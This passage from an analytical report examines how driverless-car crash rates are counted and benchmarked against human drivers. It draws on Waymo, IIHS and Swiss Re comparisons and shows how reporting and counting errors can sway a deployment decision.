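Narrowing the definition of which tows count also changed the apparent pattern of crashes. With all tows included, backing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. No backing crashes remained under the narrower definition, and the share of sideswipes between vehicles traveling in the same direction fell from about twice the human share to a third of it. Someone using the broad definition might conclude that driverless cars have a serious problem with reversing, when the data mostly reflect how companies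 recover their vehicles.

A company's policy on when to tow its cars can also determine whether a crash enters the file, because the current order requires companies to report any crash that leads to a tow, however minor the damage. Suppose two companies' cars are in the same kind of light rear-end collision, with $500 of damage and no injuries. A company that tows its car must report the crash, while one that lets its car drive away need not.

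### Empty cars and the injury count

A crash on an empty trip between passengers can injure only people outside the driverless car. The federal form has no field for the number of people on board, but its seat-belt question includes an answer for vehicles with no passengers.

Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the Waymo was carrying someone.

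Jang estimated how much this affects the comparison with human drivers. Someone was injured in 65.6% of the human crashes in this comparison but in only 28.1% of the driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Among driverless crashes with someone on board, the share was 43.8%, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points. Occupancy therefore accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity:

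(37.5 − 21.8) ÷ 37.5 ≈ 0.42.

This percentage concerns how often a crash injures someone, so it doesn't mean that 42% of any reduction in the crash rate isn't real. The estimate is also uncertain because it is based on 80 crashes of occupied vehicles, and trips with passengers may use different streets or happen at different times than empty trips.

Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the purpose of the count. Teoh and colleagues accept that exposing fewer people to injury can benefit the public, though extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse that benefit. The uncorrected injury rate per mile is misleading as a measure of how well a system drives, because a fleet could lower it by driving more miles empty, without avoiding any collisions.

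### Who publishes driverless miles

The order does not require companies to report the size of their fleets or the miles they drive, and NHTSA has declined to add mileage. The agency describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons of companies.

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles by city and by areas of about half a square mile. According to Teoh and colleagues, other companies released no mileage or only very limited figures as of July 2026. The IIHS study could therefore count crashes for several companies but calculate a rate only for Waymo, using Waymo's self-reported miles.

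Without miles, nobody can separate the three things that determine the number of crashes in the file:

reported crashes = miles × crashes per mile × share of crashes reported.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI incidents in general. Even if a company's mileage and driving stay the same, its count can rise because it has become better at detecting and reporting crashes. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers when reporting biases stay stable. In the federal crash data, the reporting bias changed in June 2025, so even one company's trend across that date can mislead.

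Comparing companies is harder still, because they drive in different places and learn of crashes in different ways. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data accurate enough for a regulator to monitor incidents can still be unsuitable for ranking companies. They also point to a conflict of interest, since the company being judged usually has the most complete record of its own miles and crashes.

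### Mixed and inferred mileage

Even when miles are available, they have to cover the same kind of driving as the crashes. Waymo's published miles cover only driverless operation, but the federal file also includes its crashes during supervised operation. The IIHS researchers found 89 possibly police-reportable Waymo crashes, of which 64 were driverless. Dividing all 89 by the 50 million driverless miles would give 1.78 crashes per million miles, 39% above the correct rate of 1.28.

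The opposite mistake makes a fleet look safer. If Waymo had also driven 25 million supervised miles, dividing the 64 driverless crashes by all 75 million miles would give 0.85 per million, a third too low. Adding the supervised crashes would make the count consistent, but the resulting rate would mix supervised and driverless operation and wouldn't describe either one.

Crash and mile counts also have to cover the same dates and places. Waymo drove about 51 million of its 271 million driverless miles between April and June 2026. Counting crashes through June but miles only through March would overstate the crash rate by about 23%. In 2025, Waymo left both the miles and the crashes from Atlanta and Mountain View out of an overall comparison because it had driven so little there.

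If a company doesn't publish its mileage, outsiders can try to estimate it from the size of its fleet. Suppose a company with 200 cars has 12 crashes in 200 days, and each car probably drives between 50 and 150 miles a day. The fleet has driven between 2 million and 6 million miles, so its observed rate is between 2 and 6 crashes per million miles. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 12 runs from about 6 to 21, which widens the plausible range to about 1 to 10 crashes per million miles. Such an estimate could show a difference between this company and a competitor only if their crash rates were far apart.

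Another weakness of inferring miles from paid rides, as Koopman did for Waymo, is that multiplying rides by typical trip length leaves out the miles that cars drive empty. The calculated crash rate will therefore be too high unless something else offsets the error. Mengesha and colleagues recommend stating how much confidence an inferred mileage deserves, and giving no estimate if the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest.

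Jang uses a method that doesn't require mileage data. In every two-vehicle rear-end collision, one vehicle strikes and the other is struck, so the two roles are equally common across all drivers. If the chance of being struck depends mainly on how much a vehicle drives, the number of times other vehicles rear-end a fleet's cars can stand in for the fleet's miles. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them. Without Waymo, which accounts for most of the data, the figure was about 14, but there were so few crashes that the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 45.

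This is fairly strong evidence that driverless vehicles, taken together, rarely run into the vehicle ahead. But it depends on the assumption that their driving style does not make others hit them more often. If they brake abruptly and are rear-ended more often as a result, the ratio makes them look better. The method also cannot show whether a fleet has many or few crashes for the distance it drives, which still requires the company's mileage.

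## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Researchers judge a driverless fleet's crash rate by comparing it with a rate for human drivers, called a human benchmark. No agency publishes a benchmark for the exact streets that robotaxis use, so researchers build one from police crash records and government traffic estimates. Their choices can change the result severalfold.

### Building a human benchmark

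The comparison starts with an outcome that records for driverless cars and human drivers both capture reasonably well, such as an injury or an airbag deployment. *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses police-reported crashes to calculate human crash rates for several areas with driverless service. Waymo's current comparison builds on that work.

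The next step is to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Waymo explains this with an example in which two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but two vehicles crashed, so the rate of crashed vehicles is 1 per 100 miles. If a driverless car also travels 100 miles and is then in a crash with a car from outside its fleet, the company's records contain one crashed vehicle and 100 miles. Comparing that with the human rate of 0.5 would make the driverless car appear to crash twice as often, even though each human driver also had one crash in 100 miles.

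It is easy to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles in national statistics. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles were compared with the national rate of crashes, an average fleet would look 78% worse than human drivers.

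Counting injured people per mile also becomes misleading as a fleet grows, because more of its crashes will involve two of its own cars. Such a crash injures as many people as one involving a single fleet car, but the injuries are divided over the miles of two. The fleet's rate of injured people therefore falls even if each car crashes just as often.

The benchmark's builder then removes the kinds of human driving that the fleet doesn't do. Waymo's benchmark keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates. The crash records and the mileage must both exclude freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than surface streets, or the rate will be wrong.

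Even within one county, a robotaxi fleet drives in different places than the average resident. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, found that Waymo's miles were more concentrated in commercial areas and on the routes between dense districts, while human drivers spent more of theirs in residential areas. They divided each county into cells of about half a square mile, calculated the human crash rate in each, and averaged those rates according to where Waymo drove. If m(s) is the fleet's mileage in cell s and λ(s) is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

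B = Σ m(s) × λ(s) ÷ Σ m(s).

Suppose people in a county drive 20 million miles downtown with 100 crashed vehicles, and 80 million in the suburbs with 160. Their rates are 5 crashed vehicles per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and the county average is 2.6. A fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs should be compared with a benchmark of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.1. If the fleet's rate is 3.5, it is 35% above the county average but 15% below the rate for people driving the same mix of places.

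Chen and colleagues used data from 21.9 million driverless miles and found that this adjustment raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco, depending on crash severity, and by 12% to 20% in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% reduction to a 34% increase. Omitting the adjustment would usually have made Waymo look worse than it was.

The adjustment doesn't account for how much people drive at night, when crash rates are generally higher, because the road-by-road traffic estimates are annual averages. Chen and colleagues used separate estimates by time of day for San Francisco and found that adjusting for time of day changed the benchmark by between −2% and +16%. They could not combine the two adjustments because no dataset had traffic by both place and hour.

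### Correcting for crashes that people don't report

The final step is to add human drivers' crashes that were not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported. If police records contain 68% of injury crashes, the full number is the recorded number divided by 0.68, which is 47% higher.

Waymo applies this correction to its benchmark for injury crashes. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Favaro and colleagues cite an older federal estimate that 24% of injury crashes go unreported, which would make the reduction about 80%.

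The estimate has no confidence interval because it combines several sources, including a national telephone survey. Reporting also varies by location, so a national correction may be too high or too low for a given city. Waymo makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, although people probably fail to report some of those too, so its comparisons for those outcomes somewhat favor human drivers.

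Teoh and colleagues at IIHS removed the driverless crashes that an ordinary driver probably would not have reported, instead of adding unreported human crashes. Adding crashes assumes that the unreported human ones resemble the minor ones that driverless companies report, while removing crashes depends on readers' judgments about short and often incomplete narratives. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, agreement between them is better evidence than either result alone.

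### The credibility paradox

Gaps in human records create what Favaro and colleagues call a "credibility paradox". The crash rate for human drivers is good for serious crashes but poor for minor ones, while a driverless fleet's rate is precise only for minor crashes.

Waymo's data are hard to compare with human driving for both very minor crashes and those causing serious injuries. Waymo has recorded many impacts that changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, but it considers a reliable human benchmark for them impossible to estimate at present. It has a usable benchmark for serious injuries, but only three such crashes to compare with it.

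The most informative comparisons are therefore in the middle of the range. Airbag crashes are especially useful because Waymo has had about 80 of them, enough for a fairly precise rate, and people are less likely to leave a crash unreported when an airbag has fired. The comparison uses no underreporting correction, and empty trips don't distort it. The reduction is 82%, the same as for injury crashes, so it is hard to attribute the injury result mainly to the underreporting correction or to empty cars.

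Favaro and colleagues also describe filling gaps in the human data with dashcam recordings and studies that record people's everyday driving, and looking for a consistent pattern across levels of severity. Such a pattern is reassuring because an error in counting scrapes would not usually affect the count of serious injuries, but it can't rule out an error that affects every level, such as a wrong estimate of how much people drive.

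### What the comparisons have found

Up to June 2026, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Over the same 271.3 million miles, human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, while Waymo had about 183. Waymo also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than the human benchmark. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, after 7.1 million miles, when the rates were 0.41 for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers. A later paper, covering 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes by type.

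The latest reductions differ greatly by crash type. At the benchmark rate, Waymo would have had about 72 injury crashes involving a single vehicle, such as running off the road, but it had 2. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with about 93 at the benchmark rate, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions. Waymo had 88 of these, almost half of all its injury crashes, compared with 169 at the benchmark rate.

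In the IIHS study, which covers 2021 to 2024, Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless crash rate with a human rate in the same urban areas. Waymo had 64 possibly police-reportable crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction would have been 88% if the researchers had counted only the 25 crashes they considered definitely reportable.

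Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second estimate came from 13 crashes, and its confidence interval just includes no difference. The study also found 81% fewer injury crashes. In another seven of the 64 crashes, the severity of any injury was unknown. Including such cases for both Waymo and human drivers would lower the reduction to about 75%.

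| Area | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's analysis (Waymo / human) | Difference | Police-reportable crashes per million miles, IIHS (Waymo / human) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | −71% | 1.10 / 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | −90% | 1.56 / 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | −65% | 1.16 / 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 | −84% | 3.60 / 3.48 | +3% |
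| Atlanta | 0.81 / 6.44 | −87% | not included | |
| All | 0.67 / 3.77 | −82% | 1.28 / 4.06 | −68% |

The overall human rate in the IIHS study weights each city by how much people drive there, but more than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix and less than a ninth were in Los Angeles. Weighting the four cities' human rates by Waymo's miles instead gives about 3.84 per million miles and a reduction of 67%, so the choice of weights hardly matters here.

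A third comparison uses insurance claims. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. An earlier Swiss Re study, covering 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims.

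These were third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks compensation for harm the insured vehicle allegedly caused, so they come closer to measuring responsibility than police records do. If another car runs into a Waymo at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo in a crash rate but will usually lead to a claim against the other driver. Claims are also counted whether or not anyone called the police. But the number of claims depends on people's willingness to seek payment and on how insurers handle their cases, which may be different when the other party is a large technology company.

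### Two benchmarks for San Francisco

In the table, San Francisco is Waymo's best large city in the company's own analysis but one of its worst in the IIHS study. The two studies use different outcomes, but their results conflict even when both count injuries. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's analysis, more than five times the 1.27 in the IIHS study. Both count crashed vehicles and exclude freeways, so neither of those choices explains the difference.

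Neither source reconciles the two numbers, but their methods allow a rough calculation.

| Step | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark | 6.71 |
| After removing the underreporting correction | about 4.6 |
| After also removing the adjustment for where Waymo drives | about 3.1 to 4.1 |
| IIHS benchmark, 2022–2023 only | 1.39 |
| IIHS benchmark, 2022–2024 | 1.27 |

The third row uses the 10% to 47% range that Chen and colleagues found for the city. Waymo has since expanded its coverage of the Bay Area, so the current adjustment may be outside that range.

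The choice of years has a small effect because the human injury rate fell from 1.39 in 2023 to 1.09 in 2024. The number of human drivers in injury crashes in the IIHS data stayed almost the same, but estimated mileage rose by 29%, from 8.2 billion to 10.5 billion. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the mileage data or a change in how the state reports it.

A gap of two to three times remains, probably mainly because of the difference in area. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urbanized area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly within the city during the study period. A mile on a quiet suburban road is less likely to end in a crash than a mile through the center of San Francisco. Other differences may contribute, such as how each group located crashes with missing coordinates and whether it included trucks.

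Besides the area, missing crash records probably contribute to the weak IIHS result in San Francisco by making human drivers look safer. Chen and colleagues point out that some Californian police agencies send the state only part of their records of crashes without injuries, or none. In the IIHS data, 53% of the San Francisco crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting, $300 instead of $1,000, explains some of that difference, but missing Californian records probably explain some of it too. When Teoh and colleagues count only injury crashes, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco is 75% instead of 35%.

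Waymo's approach is better for deciding whether a car should drive on particular streets because it estimates how often people crash on those streets, although it needs more assumptions. IIHS uses simpler public data that others can easily reproduce, but it compares city driving with driving across a metropolitan region.

The choice has a large effect on Waymo's headline result. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes that the benchmark implies. If the city is left out, the overall reduction falls from 82% to about 73%. If it is kept in but the IIHS figure of 1.27 replaces 6.71, the reduction falls to about 68%. The last calculation is too harsh on Waymo because it uses an uncorrected regional benchmark for its busiest streets, but even then the fleet has less than a third of the injury crashes expected of human drivers.

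### Which human driver is the right standard?

All these benchmarks include people who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at their phones. Scanlon and colleagues describe a comparison with all drivers as one with the "status quo". It estimates whether replacing typical human driving with a driverless fleet would reduce crashes, and it needs only data that states already collect. This comparison also supports early deployment. In a study cited by Waymo, RAND researchers modeled the release of cars only slightly better than human drivers and found that releasing them could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

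People may reasonably expect more of a machine than of the average driver. A passenger who would never get into a car with a drunk driver gains little from hearing that a robotaxi is safer than an average that includes drunk drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a fleet safe, and that it is legitimate to compare the fleet both with how people drive and with how well they could drive.

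The difference between the standards depends on how much bad drivers raise the average. If impaired people drive a share q of all miles and crash k times as often as others, then

average rate = sober rate × (1 − q + qk).

Suppose, for illustration, that impaired people drive 2% of miles and crash 10 times as often as sober drivers. The average crash rate is then 1.18 times the sober rate, so sober drivers have about 15% fewer crashes than average. A fleet with 15% fewer crashes than average would be no safer than a sober driver. Waymo's injury rate, at 82% below average, would still be 79% below the sober rate. A group of human drivers would match Waymo only if its injury-crash rate were about a fifth to a sixth of the average. The choice of comparison group could therefore change the conclusion for a fleet with a modest advantage, but it is unlikely to reverse Waymo's result for injuries.

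Nobody can calculate sober drivers' crash rate per mile with much confidence. Police record whether a driver in a crash was drunk, but no one records how many miles drunk people drive without crashing. The crash rate of an always-attentive driver is even harder to measure, since the same person may be attentive for one mile and distracted for the next. Partly for this reason, Waymo uses its attentive-driver model in simulated emergencies, but that test doesn't give a crash rate per mile.

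Swiss Re also compared Waymo with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, which often have automatic braking and other recent safety features. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these vehicles. The results imply that the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than vehicles in general. Newer cars are a fairer standard for judging what the driving system contributes, because a robotaxi is also a new car with good brakes.

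Professional drivers may be the most relevant comparison for a taxi service, since many robotaxi trips replace trips they would have driven. Waymo argues that public data on these drivers' crashes and miles are inadequate for most outcomes, but some data exist for San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares Uber drivers there with supervised automated cars and with driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise. The supervised cars crashed about as often as the human drivers. The rates include crashes without injuries, so they depend partly on how fully each group reports minor crashes.

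### Objections and replies

Critics can reasonably object that Waymo employees wrote most of this research. The company replies that its main papers passed peer review and that outsiders can repeat its calculations, because it publishes its mileage, the crashes it counts and the data behind its benchmarks. The IIHS result is more persuasive because IIHS researchers chose their own method and classified the crashes themselves, though they still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and the original crash reports.

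The precision of the comparison depends on the number of crashes in the driverless fleet, because the human rate is already very precise and a larger human sample would add almost nothing. A few hundred million driverless miles have produced enough crashes to compare injury rates, but not yet death rates. The objection that this mileage is too small to compare with the trillions of miles Americans drive each year therefore mistakes the source of the uncertainty.

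Differences in road type are a more serious concern. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Roads with limits above 45 mph accounted for 20% of the human crashes and none of Waymo's. These percentages aren't crash rates for each kind of road, which can't be calculated because the mileage data don't include speed limits. But crashes tend to be worse on faster roads, so a fleet that spends more time on slow streets might have fewer injuries even without driving better. Waymo's adjustment by location deals with part of this problem by using a human benchmark from the same map cell, but it doesn't correct for a fleet driving more on the quieter streets within a cell.

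The counting rules can also leave out some harm. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if someone alleges that the Waymo caused them, because police databases don't count untouched vehicles either. But a car that often braked for no reason and caused collisions behind it would then look safer than it was. For serious injuries, Waymo relies on police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. With only three confirmed cases, a few crashes with missing reports could double the rate if they turned out to involve serious injuries, but the count would have to rise to about 29 before the reduction fell to 50%.

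Some critics also point out that robotaxis may add traffic, so fewer crashes per mile need not mean fewer crashes in total. The total depends on how many human-driven miles the robotaxis replace, so Waymo is wrong to calculate that crashes would increase only if its service raised total mileage by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, a fleet could drive up to about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced without increasing injury crashes. But if a robotaxi trip replaces a train journey, or is one that nobody would otherwise have made, every mile adds some risk, however little total traffic grows.

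### Other companies, cities and freeways

Waymo's reductions can't be used as estimates for other companies, whose cars use different sensors and software. Without published mileage, it is impossible to know how often the other companies' vehicles crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

Jang could include every company by comparing the mix of crash types instead of their rates. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between about a fifth and just over half of the human share. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was also smaller. This fits Waymo's large reductions in single-vehicle and intersection crashes. But one company could have ten times as many crashes per mile as another with the same mix.

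Results from one city are also a poor forecast for another. Applying Waymo's overall reduction of 82% to the Phoenix benchmark of 1.95 injury crashes per million miles gives a forecast of 0.35, but the actual rate is 0.56, or 60% higher. Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does, which suggests that its past rate may be a better basis for a forecast than its percentage reduction.

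Early results in a new city can make a fleet look safer or more dangerous than it is. The IIHS finding that Waymo was no better than human drivers in Austin was based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, and by its own analysis, its injury-crash rate was 84% below the benchmark. The cars may have improved, but two crashes were too few to show how safe the fleet was.

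Freeways need a separate comparison. Both the Waymo and IIHS analyses exclude them, although 22% of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened there. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, calculates human benchmarks for freeways, but Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Waymo's advantage on city streets may not extend to freeways. Nearly half of the injury crashes it avoided were collisions with other vehicles at intersections, and about another sixth involved pedestrians or cyclists. Freeways have almost none of these crashes, but they do have front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo's reduction is smallest and speeds are much higher than in the city.

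## How counting errors can change a deployment decision

A comparison between a driverless fleet and human drivers contains errors from both sets of records. The following equation shows how they combine:

observed ratio = (d × F + e) ÷ (r × H).

F and H are the true event rates per mile for the fleet and for human drivers. The company records a share d of the fleet's real events and also counts e false events per mile, such as a pothole its software misclassifies as a collision. The benchmark includes a share r of human events, which is above 1 if a correction for underreporting is too large.

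Separating the two parts of the numerator gives

observed ratio = (d ÷ r) × (F ÷ H) + e ÷ (r × H).

Missing events scale the ratio between the two event rates, but the ratio stays correct if both sets of records miss the same share of events. False events add a fixed amount to a fleet's measured rate, so they distort it more as the fleet gets safer and has fewer real events.

Neither error depends on the number of miles. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and a fleet has 4.4, so the fleet is 10% more dangerous. If the benchmark is correct but the company records only 75% of its injury crashes, the observed ratio is on average 0.75 × 4.4 ÷ 4, or about 0.83, and the fleet looks about 17% safer than human drivers.

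| Miles driven | Injury crashes recorded, on average | Typical 95% interval for the ratio | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 33 | 0.57 to 1.16 | 1.10 |
| 100 million | 330 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 1.10 |
| 1 billion | 3,300 | 0.80 to 0.85 | 1.10 |

The interval narrows around the wrong number. At 10 million miles it still includes the truth, but at 100 million it doesn't.

### A release rule and the cost of getting it wrong

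Suppose the company releases a system only if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 1, so that the data appear to rule out a fleet more dangerous than human drivers. The fleet in the table has about a 17% chance of passing with 10 million miles of data and about a 95% chance with 100 million. The rule guards against random error, but if the count is biased, more data can make the wrong decision almost certain.

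Releasing this fleet would cause 0.4 extra injury crashes per million miles, or 20 over 50 million miles. The opposite mistake is to hold back a fleet that is safer than human drivers. If that fleet's true rate were 2 injury crashes per million miles, every 50 million miles it was kept from driving would mean 100 injury crashes it could have prevented, provided its trips would have replaced human driving.

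If these were the only two possibilities and p were the chance that the fleet was the dangerous one, release would reduce the expected number of injury crashes as long as 20p was less than 100(1 − p), or p was below 83%. A company that insisted on p below 5% would be treating an extra injury crash as about 95 times as bad as one it failed to prevent. Some caution is reasonable because the people a bad release injures never agreed to the experiment, and a system that causes more injuries might also cause deaths. But a strict rule can also lead to injuries, by delaying a fleet that would have prevented crashes.

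Introducing driverless cars nationwide when they are just better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but a weaker one for releasing a particular system, because a biased count can make a fleet that is slightly worse than human drivers look slightly better.

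Neither mistake is easy to discover afterwards. A company that wrongly delays a release collects no driverless miles that could reveal the error. If it wrongly releases the system instead, it collects plenty of miles, but if it still fails to count a quarter of its injury crashes, its records will keep making the fleet look safer than human drivers.

Each of the four examples below changes one part of a count to see whether the decision would change. The error sizes are illustrative, not estimates of the actual errors.

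### Illustration 1: Waymo without the underreporting correction

Without the correction for unreported human crashes, the human benchmark for Waymo is 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it falls from 82% to about 74%. The upper end of the interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the benchmark rises from 0.21 to about 0.30, still far below 1.

At the uncorrected rate, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo counted 183. The reduction would disappear only if Waymo had missed another 513, or about three in four of its injury crashes. At the corrected rate, it would have to have missed 841.

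A harsh test combines the two errors. Among Waymo's 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues found 14 with a known injury and 7 of unknown severity. If all 7 had injured someone, the injury count would have been 50% higher. Raising Waymo's 183 by the same 50% gives about 275, still 61% below the uncorrected benchmark. This test probably exaggerates the problem, because Waymo already counts crashes of unknown severity if the report mentions an injury.

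The same correction could decide the outcome for a fleet with a smaller advantage. A fleet with 3 injury crashes per million miles is 20% below the corrected benchmark and 17% above the uncorrected one. With enough miles, the same driving would pass the release rule under the corrected benchmark and fail it under the uncorrected one. Driving more miles would not help the company determine which benchmark was right.

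### Illustration 2: two crashes in Austin

In the IIHS study, Waymo had two possibly police-reportable crashes in about 555,000 driverless miles in Austin. That is about 3.6 per million miles, close to the human rate of 3.48. One crash fewer would have lowered Waymo's rate to about 1.8, roughly half the human rate, and one more would have raised it to about 5.4, roughly 55% above the human rate.

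| Crashes | Rate per million miles | Compared with human drivers | Exact 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 48% lower | 0.05 to 10.0 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 3% higher | 0.44 to 13.0 |
| 3 | 5.41 | 55% higher | 1.1 to 15.8 |

A single judgment about one crash report could have changed the result for Austin. Teoh and colleagues read 37 reports from all companies there, covering supervised and driverless operation. They classed 5 crashes as police-reportable, 2 as "maybe" and 30 as not reportable. If they wrongly put one driverless Waymo crash among the 30, the correct result would have been that Waymo crashed 55% more often than human drivers in Austin.

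The release decision, however, would have been the same in every row. The interval for two crashes runs from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate, so the fleet fails the rule. It would have failed even with no crashes, because the upper end of the interval would still have been 6.6 crashes per million miles. A fleet in Austin needed at least 1.06 million crash-free miles to pass.

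Counting errors have little effect on a careful decision when a company has driven very few miles, because the decision rule already prevents deployment. They are more dangerous to someone who looks only at the percentage difference, and to a company with enough miles for a narrow interval.

### Illustration 3: Waymo's simulated crashes in 2020

Waymo's 2020 data include eight crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag, of which three actually happened and five were simulated. Counting all eight over about 6.2 million miles gives a rate of 1.30 per million miles. Waymo's current benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix is 1.32, so the system would have looked about as safe as they are. The comparison is rough because the benchmark covers later years and a different mix of streets.

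If the simulation had produced twice as many of these crashes as it should have, the correct number would be 2.5 and the total rate would fall to 0.89, 32% below the benchmark. If it had produced half as many as it should have, the correct number would be 10 and the total rate would rise to 2.1, 60% above the benchmark.

Errors of this size are possible because the outcome of a simulated crash can depend on small details. In one of the five, a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign and the Waymo slowed from 44 to 31 mph before the impact. In two others, something blocked the view between the Waymo and a car about to enter its path. If the model had made the other driver brake slightly earlier or later, the crash might not have happened or might not have set off an airbag. Schwall and colleagues accept that future models may produce different outcomes.

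With only eight crashes, random error creates a wider range of possible rates than halving and doubling the number of simulated crashes does. The 95% interval for the rate is 0.56 to 2.6 per million miles. If Waymo had driven ten times as far and had 30 actual and 50 simulated crashes, the interval would have narrowed to 1.0 to 1.6, but the range from halving and doubling would still have been 0.89 to 2.1. Beyond that point, a better model of how people react would improve the estimate more than additional miles would.

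### Illustration 4: a near-crash detector with few false alarms

Companies can't watch every mile of video, so they use software to search for near-crashes. SHRP 2, a study that recorded everyday driving in six parts of the US, provides a rough rate for human drivers. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) lists about 7,000 near-crashes in 34.5 million miles, or about 200 per million. An algorithm flagged these events, and experts checked the video.

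Suppose a driverless fleet has 100 near-crashes per million miles, half the human rate of 200. Its detector catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm only once every 5,000 miles. In a million miles, it reports 90 real near-crashes and 200 false ones. The observed ratio of the fleet's rate to the human rate is (90 + 200) ÷ 200, or 1.45, so the fleet appears to have 45% more near-crashes than human drivers. After 100 million miles, the interval would be narrow, about 1.43 to 1.47, but almost three times the true ratio of 0.5.

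Using the same detector for human drivers would help but wouldn't remove the error. It would find 180 real near-crashes and 200 false ones per million human miles, so the ratio of driverless to human events would be 290 ÷ 380, or 0.76. Adding the same number of false events to both sides pulls the ratio toward 1, which makes any improvement or deterioration look smaller than it is.

A crash detector that rarely mistakes harmless driving for a crash can still produce mostly false alarms. *VZCrash* (Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo and colleagues, 2026) covers 735,000 episodes of harsh driving, such as sudden braking, collected from about 123,000 commercial vehicles over 48 hours. Only 143 were confirmed crashes. A simple detector that looked for strong jolts, set to catch 75% of these crashes, also flagged 780 episodes that weren't crashes. Those were only 0.1% of the harmless episodes, but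 they made up 88% of the detector's alarms.

The best model caught the same share with 10 false alarms, so the problem is solvable. But laboratory scores would not have shown how much the detectors differed. On a test set where 16% of episodes were crashes, the simple detector scored nearly 90% on a standard measure that combines missed crashes and false alarms, and the best models scored about 97.5%. On the 735,000 real episodes, the best score fell to about 86%. A company that chooses a detector for its accuracy on a balanced test set still has to find out how many false alarms the detector raises per mile.

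### Comparing one software version with another

A company deciding whether to replace version A with version B can often avoid some of these errors. If it records the same share of crashes for both versions and has few false events, the missing crashes don't affect the ratio of the two rates. An update that changes the share recorded will distort that ratio. If version A recorded 80% of minor contacts and version B records 95%, the recorded rate will rise by 19% even if the cars drive exactly as before. A new vehicle model can have a similar effect. Bianconcini and colleagues found that their detectors did worse on the largest vehicles, partly because a heavy vehicle moves less in a light collision.

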